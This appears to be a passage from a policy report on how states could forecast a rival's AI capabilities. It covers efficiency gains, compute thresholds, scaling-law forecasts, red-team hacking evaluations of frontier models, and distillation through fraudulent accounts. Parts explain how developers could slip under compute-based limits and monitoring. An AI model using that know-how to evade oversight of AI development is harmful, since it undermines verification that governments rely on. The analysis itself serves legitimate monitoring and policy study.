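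Such comparisons often depend on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, which would compound to 244 million-fold in a year. Epoch AI discards results this absurd, but the same noise affects the estimates it keeps.

Experiments give lower figures. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times more compute-efficient, while multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. An analyst who multiplies the separate gains from a rival's published improvements will overestimate their combined effect.

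The exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. To match a transformer, an LSTM needed about 8 times the compute at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. They extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold efficiency gain. Their estimate of the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year, compared with 22,000-fold in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study.

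The 352 figure is much less certain than the measured gains. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 requires extrapolating more than 100,000-fold. But if the figure is roughly right, much of the measured "progress" came from running one old invention on larger and larger clusters. A rival whose cluster stopped growing would not get that part of the gain.

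Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effect of better data from that of better model design. They trained small models on combinations of the public methods and public text collections of 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had the same effect as 12 times more compute, and better design the same effect as 3.7 times more. Together they gave a gain of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Patel and Han expected a figure below Ho's because their models were too small to benefit from some improvements and they left out synthetic data and new text from human experts.

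| Estimate | What it compares | Gain in one year | Gain in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models built with public methods and data | 1.57 times | 2.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1 times | 4.4 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Published errors in predicting text | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on many benchmarks, main method | 6 times | 36 times |
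| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10 times (2 to 50) | 100 times (4 to 2,500) |

The low figures come from controlled experiments on small models, which leave out most of what developers have done since 2024. The high figures cover frontier models, but some of these models learned from the outputs of larger models whose compute the figures don't include. For a monitor, the low figures are therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

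These rates give the speed in the time-left formula if capability rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles and the frontier's training compute grows fivefold a year. If better methods multiply effective compute by 2.1 a year, they account for about a third of the frontier's progress. If they multiply it by ten, their share is about three fifths. A rival whose training compute stopped growing would still move at 0.3 to 0.6 of the frontier's speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate in the same range that attributes 46 per cent of the growth in METR's time horizon to software.

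The rival would be slower if its methods needed larger clusters to work well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a ceiling set by training compute. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that the ceiling is permanent. Researchers may have found methods that suit large clusters because their clusters were growing, and a country short of chips would have an incentive to look for methods that suit smaller ones.

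### Gains from further training, tools and longer running time

Most of these studies barely cover improvements made after pre-training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. An analyst watching for a larger pre-training run would have seen none and might have concluded that OpenAI had stalled.

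Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models performed as well on science and mathematics tests as models with ten times the training compute. An older survey found that a single technique applied after pre-training, such as giving a model tools, usually improved performance as much as increasing training compute 5 to 30 times. These gains overlap and vary by task, so multiplying them would repeat the mistake that Gundlach and colleagues identified.

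Monitors can also use the fact that a model working ten times longer on each problem occupies its chips ten times longer, so a cluster of fixed size can work on only a tenth as many problems. But running a model is also getting cheaper. Based on the prices of open-weight models on a graduate-level science test, Tadepalli uses a rate of decline equivalent to prices falling by a factor of about 3.2 a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. At that rate, after two years the same cluster could run ten times as many copies of an equally capable model, or let each copy work ten times as long.

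That figure is close to the 2.8 times a year for training, but partly by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such estimates measure different things, and that distillation explains most of the fall in running costs. A rival can therefore run models as capable as last year's at low cost without having found a less expensive way to develop more capable ones.

### How much of a new method outsiders can see

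Outsiders usually estimate the quality of a rival's methods by taking its model's score, working out how much of that score the training compute explains, and attributing the rest to methods. Any error in the compute estimate, such as overlooking smuggled chips, therefore distorts their estimate of the methods. They cannot make this estimate for an unreleased model because they do not have its score.

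Published methods spread widely. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 listed for V3. Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, and open weights let anyone inspect a model's architecture.

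The weights do not come with a record of how the developer filtered its text or designed its reinforcement-learning tasks. If Patel and Han are right that data has mattered more than design, outsiders can most easily see the less important part. A developer could also discover a better training recipe and use it on its existing chips without ordering anything or publishing a paper. Arnold's example of a missed Chinese breakthrough depends on this kind of secret.

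Developers seem to have substantial private know-how. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. After allowing for compute and release date, they found that the most efficient developers got up to 61 times as much from their compute as small developers did. Even within a single company, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. A national average is therefore a poor guide to the efficiency of a rival's best project.

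But these large differences were mostly among smaller models. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to training compute. They used rough outside estimates of compute for the large proprietary models, but leaving those models out did not change the pattern. They also excluded reasoning models, so their result does not rule out a large hidden gain in post-training.

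Even a modest hidden gain can matter. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, a private method that makes training three times as efficient is worth about five months of progress. A rival that seemed eight months of progress short of the threshold would really be about three months short once it had trained a model with the new method.

A monitor could also watch the researchers. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit many of the best for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Watching researchers would help reveal a new project, but not a discovery by a team that already works together.

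### Whether discoveries need large experiments

Barnett's 2025 paper suggests that researchers often do not need huge clusters to find better methods, so a rival's chip count may not show how fast its methods can improve. About half of the 36 innovations it studied would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single chip running at the speed DeepSeek got from each of its chips when training V3 could do that in under a day and a half.

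But among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, a typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. That would be a serious obstacle for a university, but it is less than 0.04 per cent of Zakaria's estimate of the compute available to Chinese companies. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

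The catalogue probably understates how much computing the discoveries took. It counts the experiments reported in each original paper, but not failed attempts, earlier work or later full-scale tests. It also leaves out post-training and closed developers' unpublished methods. But researchers with fewer chips could have stopped unpromising experiments sooner.

The need to test at full size is the main reason to think that large clusters still matter. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so a small experiment would have greatly understated its importance. Similarly, reasoning training would probably have achieved little with a model as weak as GPT-2. Other innovations lose their advantage with scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, on those that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

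*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how far extra research labour can replace compute, and gets opposite answers from two versions of its model. In the first, labour and compute are good substitutes, so a rival short of chips could compensate with more researchers, human or AI. In the second, which assumes that experiments must grow along with frontier models, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more compute. The data on research compute and wages are too limited to show which version is right.

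Barnett's evidence is strongest for inventing a method, while the evidence that large experiments matter is mostly about testing whether the method works at the frontier. A monitor should therefore not expect to detect the invention. Chip counts are more useful for judging how many promising ideas a rival can test at full size and how soon it can build a frontier model using those that work.

### What happens to a fixed compute limit

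Some rules use training compute as a stand-in for danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so needs extra safeguards, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A state could use a similar threshold as a red line, though the Act does not ban models that exceed its own.

Suppose a model needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a dangerous capability. At the 2024 rate, a developer could reach it two years later with 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold improvement a year, 10^23 would be enough. The limit would still catch the largest training runs, which keep growing, but it would miss some developers who could build the model it was meant to catch.

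DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5 in CAISI's tests, yet its reported parameters and training tokens imply about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, just under the European threshold. Post-training may have pushed the total above it, but outsiders cannot know unless DeepSeek discloses how much compute that took.

Monitors also have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, a developer could train it in the same time on 1,000 chips once methods have improved 100-fold. That improvement would take about six years at Gundlach and colleagues' rate, four and a half at the 2024 rate and two at Epoch AI's.

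Methods whose benefits depend on scale might slow this fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that they had no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones. Mertens and colleagues did find that, among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a general-knowledge test fell 50-fold in about two years. But the smaller model in that comparison, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, was cut down from a larger model, and the 50-fold figure omits the compute used to train that larger model.

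A regulator could lower the limit on a schedule, but would have to choose a rate. If it cut the limit eightfold every two years and methods improved tenfold a year, the limit would be about 12 times too high after two years. If methods improved only 2.1 times a year, the limit would be nearly twice as strict as intended. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well, and that research is much harder to verify than the size of a data centre.

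## Predicting what the next model will be able to do

An analyst who has counted a rival's chips and judged its methods can roughly estimate how large its next model could be, but still has to predict what that model will be able to do. The people building the model have the most evidence for that prediction, and a spy can copy their forecast. But if even they cannot tell which skills the model will have, those skills remain a mystery in Nye's sense until someone trains and tests it.

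### Scaling laws and the GPT-4 forecast

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and developers track its average error, which they call the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls smoothly as models, data and compute grow. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws, and a common form is:

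loss = a ÷ C^b + c

C is training compute, and a developer estimates the constants a, b and c from small training runs. The constant c is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would remove 11 per cent of the remaining error above c.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known use of such a law. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI accurately forecast its final loss from models that had used up to 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI also tried to predict a practical skill, using a set of short programming problems called HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and extrapolated from models trained with at least 1,000 times less compute. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse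 than expected on the easiest group.

The method works only if small models solve a problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate. It therefore works worst on problems that only the new model can solve, the ones a rival state would most like to know about.

In one task, Hindsight Neglect, models must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, so extrapolating the trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did far better. OpenAI concluded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

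### Why smooth progress can look like a jump

Researchers had already collected many cases of sudden improvement. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In three-digit addition, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP, five times as much, so an analyst who knew the threshold for one developer's models could still be wrong about another's.

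Developers also misread failures. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at the task with the same basic design and about eight times the compute.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of benchmarks appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only if the whole answer matched exactly, and the other only if the model ranked the correct option first. Under either rule, a nearly right answer scores the same as a completely wrong one.

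Suppose a task has several steps, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is then the chance of success at one step, multiplied by itself once for each step:

| Success at each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 32-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
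| 97.5% | 78% | 44% |

The error rate falls steadily, halving with each row. Yet on the 32-step task, the model appears to do nothing in the first two rows and then becomes useful. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack that also has 32 steps. A model with a 90 per cent chance of completing each step would most likely fail all ten times if given ten attempts, and testers could easily conclude that it was far from succeeding. The table is only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and depend on one another. But it shows why the average number of steps completed gives earlier warning than the number of finished attacks.

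Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of fully correct answers, the jump became a smooth curve. When they still counted only fully correct answers but set many more questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance.

A jump can still do harm. An attacker who completes 31 of 32 steps may achieve nothing, so the sudden rise in finished attacks is what matters to the victim. But the argument implies that someone who measures each step could see the rise coming, provided they had thought to test for that attack.

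Evidence also suggests that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two sets of exam questions rose sharply once the loss fell below a certain level. The same pattern appeared even when the researchers gave partial credit for the probability a model assigned to the correct answer.

### How often the curves hold

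*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or followed no clear trend. Small changes in the test could also change the trend. On one set of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in the number of answer choices and in other ways.

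The models in these studies were small and the tasks mostly academic, so 39 per cent is not an estimate for a frontier developer's forecasts. Better scoring also helps, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, finds that it cannot remove all the irregularity. The review also cites a result that loss is a good guide to capability as long as the training data stays the same. This favours insiders, because a developer knows when it has changed its data and an outsider usually doesn't. But the developer loses this guide whenever it improves the data, and better data may have been the larger source of past progress.

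Chance can also affect whether a model gains an ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. At some sizes, the models split into those that had learned to add long numbers and those that had not. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but anyone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump.

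They found a similar split when they reset a small language model's last layers 80 times, retraining it each time with a little exam material. Some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions and others hardly ever gave a valid answer. A model three times the size learned the format every time. Frontier developers cannot afford to train the same model hundreds of times, so they cannot easily measure how much luck affects their own results. The experiments suggest that luck matters most for skills that models are just becoming able to learn.

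### Forecasting the results of reinforcement learning

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, for which developers have less experience with forecasts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate:

gain so far = greatest possible gain ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the amount that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its path up to 100,000. But they extrapolated over only a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI had extrapolated over a factor of at least 1,000. They also measured success on mathematics problems of the same kind as those used in training.

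The most a model can gain from training depends on details that outsiders rarely see. In one experiment, storing certain numbers more precisely during training raised the model's projected maximum success rate from 52 to 61 per cent. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones. An outsider who knew only a run's compute budget could not have predicted its result.

In the experiments reported in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with a lower loss after pre-training almost always did better after reinforcement learning as well. A developer can therefore tell before reinforcement learning whether it has a strong base model.

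Neither result shows what happens to skills that the developer did not train. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems made the Qwen model better at programming but did not help it on every task.

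The results also depended on the number of attempts. After training, the models often solved more mathematics problems on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries. On a rare planning skill, the Qwen model improved on both measures, from 4 to 10 per cent on the first try and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024. The second figure matters more to a hacker who can make a thousand attempts, but developers seldom publish it.

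These models had 12 and 14 billion parameters, far below the frontier. But the finding is directly relevant to dangerous skills, because developers may not train for them. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy.

### Was Mythos Preview above the trend?

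Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent test of how well anyone can predict what a frontier model will be able to do. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its models' scores on its capability index, one before a chosen date and one after it. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on the date. The 4.3 came from the latest date, where the second line covered only about two months of progress, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's score also had wide error bars, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well.

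Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reads Anthropic's index as showing that Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two months. But outside estimates that converted the model's score to Epoch AI's public index placed it roughly on trend. A reader of the article pointed out that both claims start from Anthropic's data. The first compares Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, and the second compares it with the whole frontier. If Anthropic had been behind its competitors, the same model could be a jump for the company and ordinary progress for the industry.

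Todd considered four explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its competitors.
- The company had increased its training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos Preview's price, about five times that of its predecessor, suggested a much larger model.
- AI systems were learning general skills that made long tasks suddenly easier.
- AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

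Todd found the first two most plausible. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research but withheld the details. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back within the error bars of the old trend. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's speed makes a pure fluke less likely.

The jump was clearer in hacking. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, but Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did so reliably. Mythos Preview still failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and it found no new way to escape a properly configured sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted software.

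UK AISI was already having trouble keeping its trend up to date. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking task that frontier models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every eight months, or growing about threefold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat the new trend by a wide margin, and UK AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

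Anthropic's staff seem to have discovered the extent of Mythos Preview's hacking ability by testing it. Futurism's *Myth or Legend?* quotes the company's Frontier Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, as saying, "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different". Early signs in training had given some warning, but Anthropic restricted the model beyond what its own policy required, which suggests that it had not planned for a model like this.

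### ARC-AGI-3 and the problem of scores near zero

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out the rules. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard software, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's score as 79 per cent with the standard software.

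In March, an analyst could not have fitted a useful trend to those scores. A model one improvement away from success and a model years away can both score close to zero, as in the 32-step example. ARC-AGI-3 was therefore good evidence that models lacked a skill, but very weak evidence of how long they would lack it.

GPT-6.2 Astra also scored nearly 30 percentage points higher with adapted software around it, so even a correct forecast of its standard score would have been too low for that setup.

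### Developers' public forecasts

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, Anthropic put the AI-written share of its own merged code at "more than 80 per cent". Amodei was right about the direction but too early, even for his own company, which had unusually good access to the models.

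Anthropic made the opposite mistake about its competitors. In April 2026 it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Within a month, UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking challenges. Epoch AI's index still showed Mythos Preview four to five months ahead, so the forecast was less wrong by that measure.

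That second error probably involved a secret more than a mystery. OpenAI must have been well into developing GPT-5.5 when Anthropic made its estimate, so a source inside OpenAI could have corrected the estimate. Amodei's error was about how quickly the technology would improve and spread, which no stolen file could have settled. One forecast was too early and the other too late, so an analyst cannot correct a developer's forecasts by always adding or subtracting a few months. Forecasts of full research automation are even harder to judge because most of the predicted dates have not arrived.

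### Forecasting trends and forecasting skills

The evidence supports forecasts of averages more than forecasts of particular skills. A developer that keeps its methods and data fairly stable can predict the loss of a much larger model. An outsider with a long series of test scores can make a reasonable estimate of general capability a few months ahead, though UK AISI's experience shows that a trend can need revising within three months. Neither can confidently predict which model will first break into a well-defended network or design a dangerous experiment.

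The difference matters for the time-left formula. Suppose a state draws its red line at a particular hacking skill and judges a rival to be eight months of trend progress short of it. If the rival's next model is as far ahead of the trend as Mythos Preview was on Epoch AI's cyber index, the rival will be one month short as soon as that model exists. The same model could look ordinary on a general index, so an analyst watching only that index would have no reason to change the estimate. The range for a single skill should therefore be wider than for general capability, but one or two past jumps are too few to determine how much wider.

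A spy can't steal confirmation that a model has a new skill until the developer has tested for it. In the six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a spy could have stolen the test results. Before the training run, a spy could have learned the compute budget, the results of small-scale experiments and the expected loss, but probably not which skills the model would have. Even excellent intelligence may therefore give a state only weeks of warning about a particular dangerous skill before the model's release.

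## Allowing for stolen weights and distillation

A forecast based on a rival's chips and methods assumes that the rival does its own work, but the rival can also copy the leader's. If it steals the leader's weights, it has the leader's model. It can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the leader's outputs. This saves some of the work but leaves much still to do. Most of the public evidence concerns distillation, and much of that evidence comes from American companies and officials who want to stop the practice.

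### What distillation transfers

In its original technical sense, distillation means training a model to match the probabilities that a stronger model gives to each possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models generally hide those probabilities, so competitors train on the finished text instead. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists four ways to use a stronger model. A developer can have it write new training examples, collect its step-by-step reasoning, use it to remove errors from existing data, or have it grade the weaker model's answers during reinforcement learning. The stronger model runs on its owner's chips, so a count of the follower's chips doesn't include this computing.

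Training on a model's reasoning as well as its answers can help much more than training on the answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training a model with 3 billion parameters on outputs from three commercial models. The model solved 3 per cent of a set of school-level word problems when trained only on questions and answers, and 52 to 55 per cent when the reasoning was included. But on a harder set, the reasoning raised its score only from 11 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent.

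A follower also needs a large model of its own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares versions of Alibaba's Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. R1, which activates 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 72 per cent on graduate-level science questions. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 per cent.

Distillation contributes less to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) explains that copied examples mainly provide a starting point, because a model has to succeed occasionally before its developer can reward it. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without any such examples, though this was less efficient. CNAS sees more value in using a stronger model as a grader, since judging a long programming task takes a capable model.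 Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, replies in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that such grading is unreliable, and that a model as expensive as Claude Fable 5 would cost too much to use for it. He expects distillation to matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning.

### The accusations of February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The totals in the last column are based on Lambert's estimate, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, that each exchange might contain 10,000 to 25,000 tokens.

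| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and answers that would pass Chinese censorship | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | 130 to 325 billion |

A third of Lambert's total is about 8 to 20 times the 6.4 billion tokens of examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1, which is less than the "orders of magnitude" CNAS gives for the same comparison. DeepSeek's own share is smaller than the R1 dataset, and Lambert expected that share to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek V4, the model that CAISI later placed eight months behind the American frontier. The amounts for Moonshot and MiniMax were large enough to matter. Lambert's institute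 used 20 billion tokens of such examples for its Olmo 3 model.

These figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in concluding that Chinese progress depends on American models. But it says it traced some of the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Toner (2026) noted in testimony to the US Senate that OpenAI and Google had also reported campaigns by Chinese companies, and that all three American companies considered this a breach of their terms of service. That makes the campaigns a contractual violation, unlike taking the weights, which would be theft.

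Some Chinese researchers have acknowledged the practice. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

### Whether Kimi K3's weak hacking points to copying

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. In July, within a week of Kimi K3's release, Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 and had built an internal platform for the purpose, according to CyberScoop.

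Fable 5 is unlikely to be the source of much of K3. It was withdrawn in June, so it had been on sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot released K3. Lambert concludes that distilling Fable probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot could still have distilled the older Claude models that Anthropic accused it of using.

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the accusations on 27 July. Its spokesperson said they "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. A short gap does make it unlikely that a Chinese developer distilled the latest American model, but a developer could also stay a few months behind by steadily distilling slightly older ones.

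K3 is far behind American models in hacking but not on general benchmarks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this pattern supports the allegation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would get many examples of ordinary programming but few of hacking. The American and British testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured hacking skills that distillers could hardly have accessed.

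If the filters explain the gap, the gap should be much smaller on equally demanding tasks that they don't block. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 allow a rough check. GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 5.2 times V4's on hacking challenges, 4.5 times on rewriting programs in another language and 4.4 times on abstract reasoning. Filters against cyberattacks would not have blocked the last two kinds of task, yet V4 was nearly as far behind on them. K3 could differ, since Moonshot apparently took far more from Claude than DeepSeek did. Testing K3 on long, harmless programming tasks would be a better check.

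K3's scores also have simpler explanations. CNAS points out that developers with limited resources may concentrate on skills that sell, which would produce the same pattern as distillation. K3 may also have been weaker at long tasks in general. The Decoder itself notes that the results fit the four-to-seven-month lag that UK AISI had estimated for open models. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) cites the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample to the claim that distilled models are always inferior. K3's hacking scores are therefore weak evidence of copying. Anthropic's account records are stronger evidence that Moonshot used Claude, though they do not show how much K3 gained from it.

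### How many months distillation saves

Measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS explains that outside analysts have neither the Chinese developer's base model nor its data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Lambert doubts that anyone could easily express the benefit in months.

Epoch AI instead offers a weak guess that distillation can make training several times as compute-efficient across a broad range of skills, but probably not ten times. Tenfold is roughly the compute advantage that frontier companies have over many Chinese developers. The guess is based on Olmo 3 and similar cases. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, but its developers also made other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings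 from distillation.

If "several times" means two to five, and effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, distillation is worth about three to seven months of progress. A model that trails by eight months with distillation might trail by 11 to 15 without it. This conversion is crude, because distillation probably helps much more with some skills than with others.

The later crackdown could have provided better evidence. During the autumn, Anthropic limited how customers' software can handle Claude's recorded reasoning, and for its newest models the limit applies to every account. One person familiar with Z.ai's plans told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5. But the American rule on overseas chips took effect in the same month that Z.ai had hoped to release the model. If Chinese developers now fall further behind,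 analysts will struggle to separate the effects of losing Claude's answers from those of losing chips.

Developers may also find substitutes for distilling American models. Beren argues that Chinese experts could write the kind of training examples that American companies buy from specialists, though CNAS says China's industry for such data is relatively undeveloped. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that independent developers will suffer most, because those inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. Chinese developers can also learn from one another's open-weight models, so a skill that one of them copied from Claude can spread even after Anthropic closes the accounts used to copy it.

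The U.S. government had moved more slowly than the companies. In July, the Commerce Department was investigating Chinese developers' access to American chips, and *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* (Schwartz) reported preliminary talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. By mid-October, the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

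### What stolen weights give a thief

Stolen weights close the gap at once because they are the finished model. The thief can run it without the owner's filters, train it further, and read the output probabilities that companies hide from customers. The stolen model may also be one the owner has not released.

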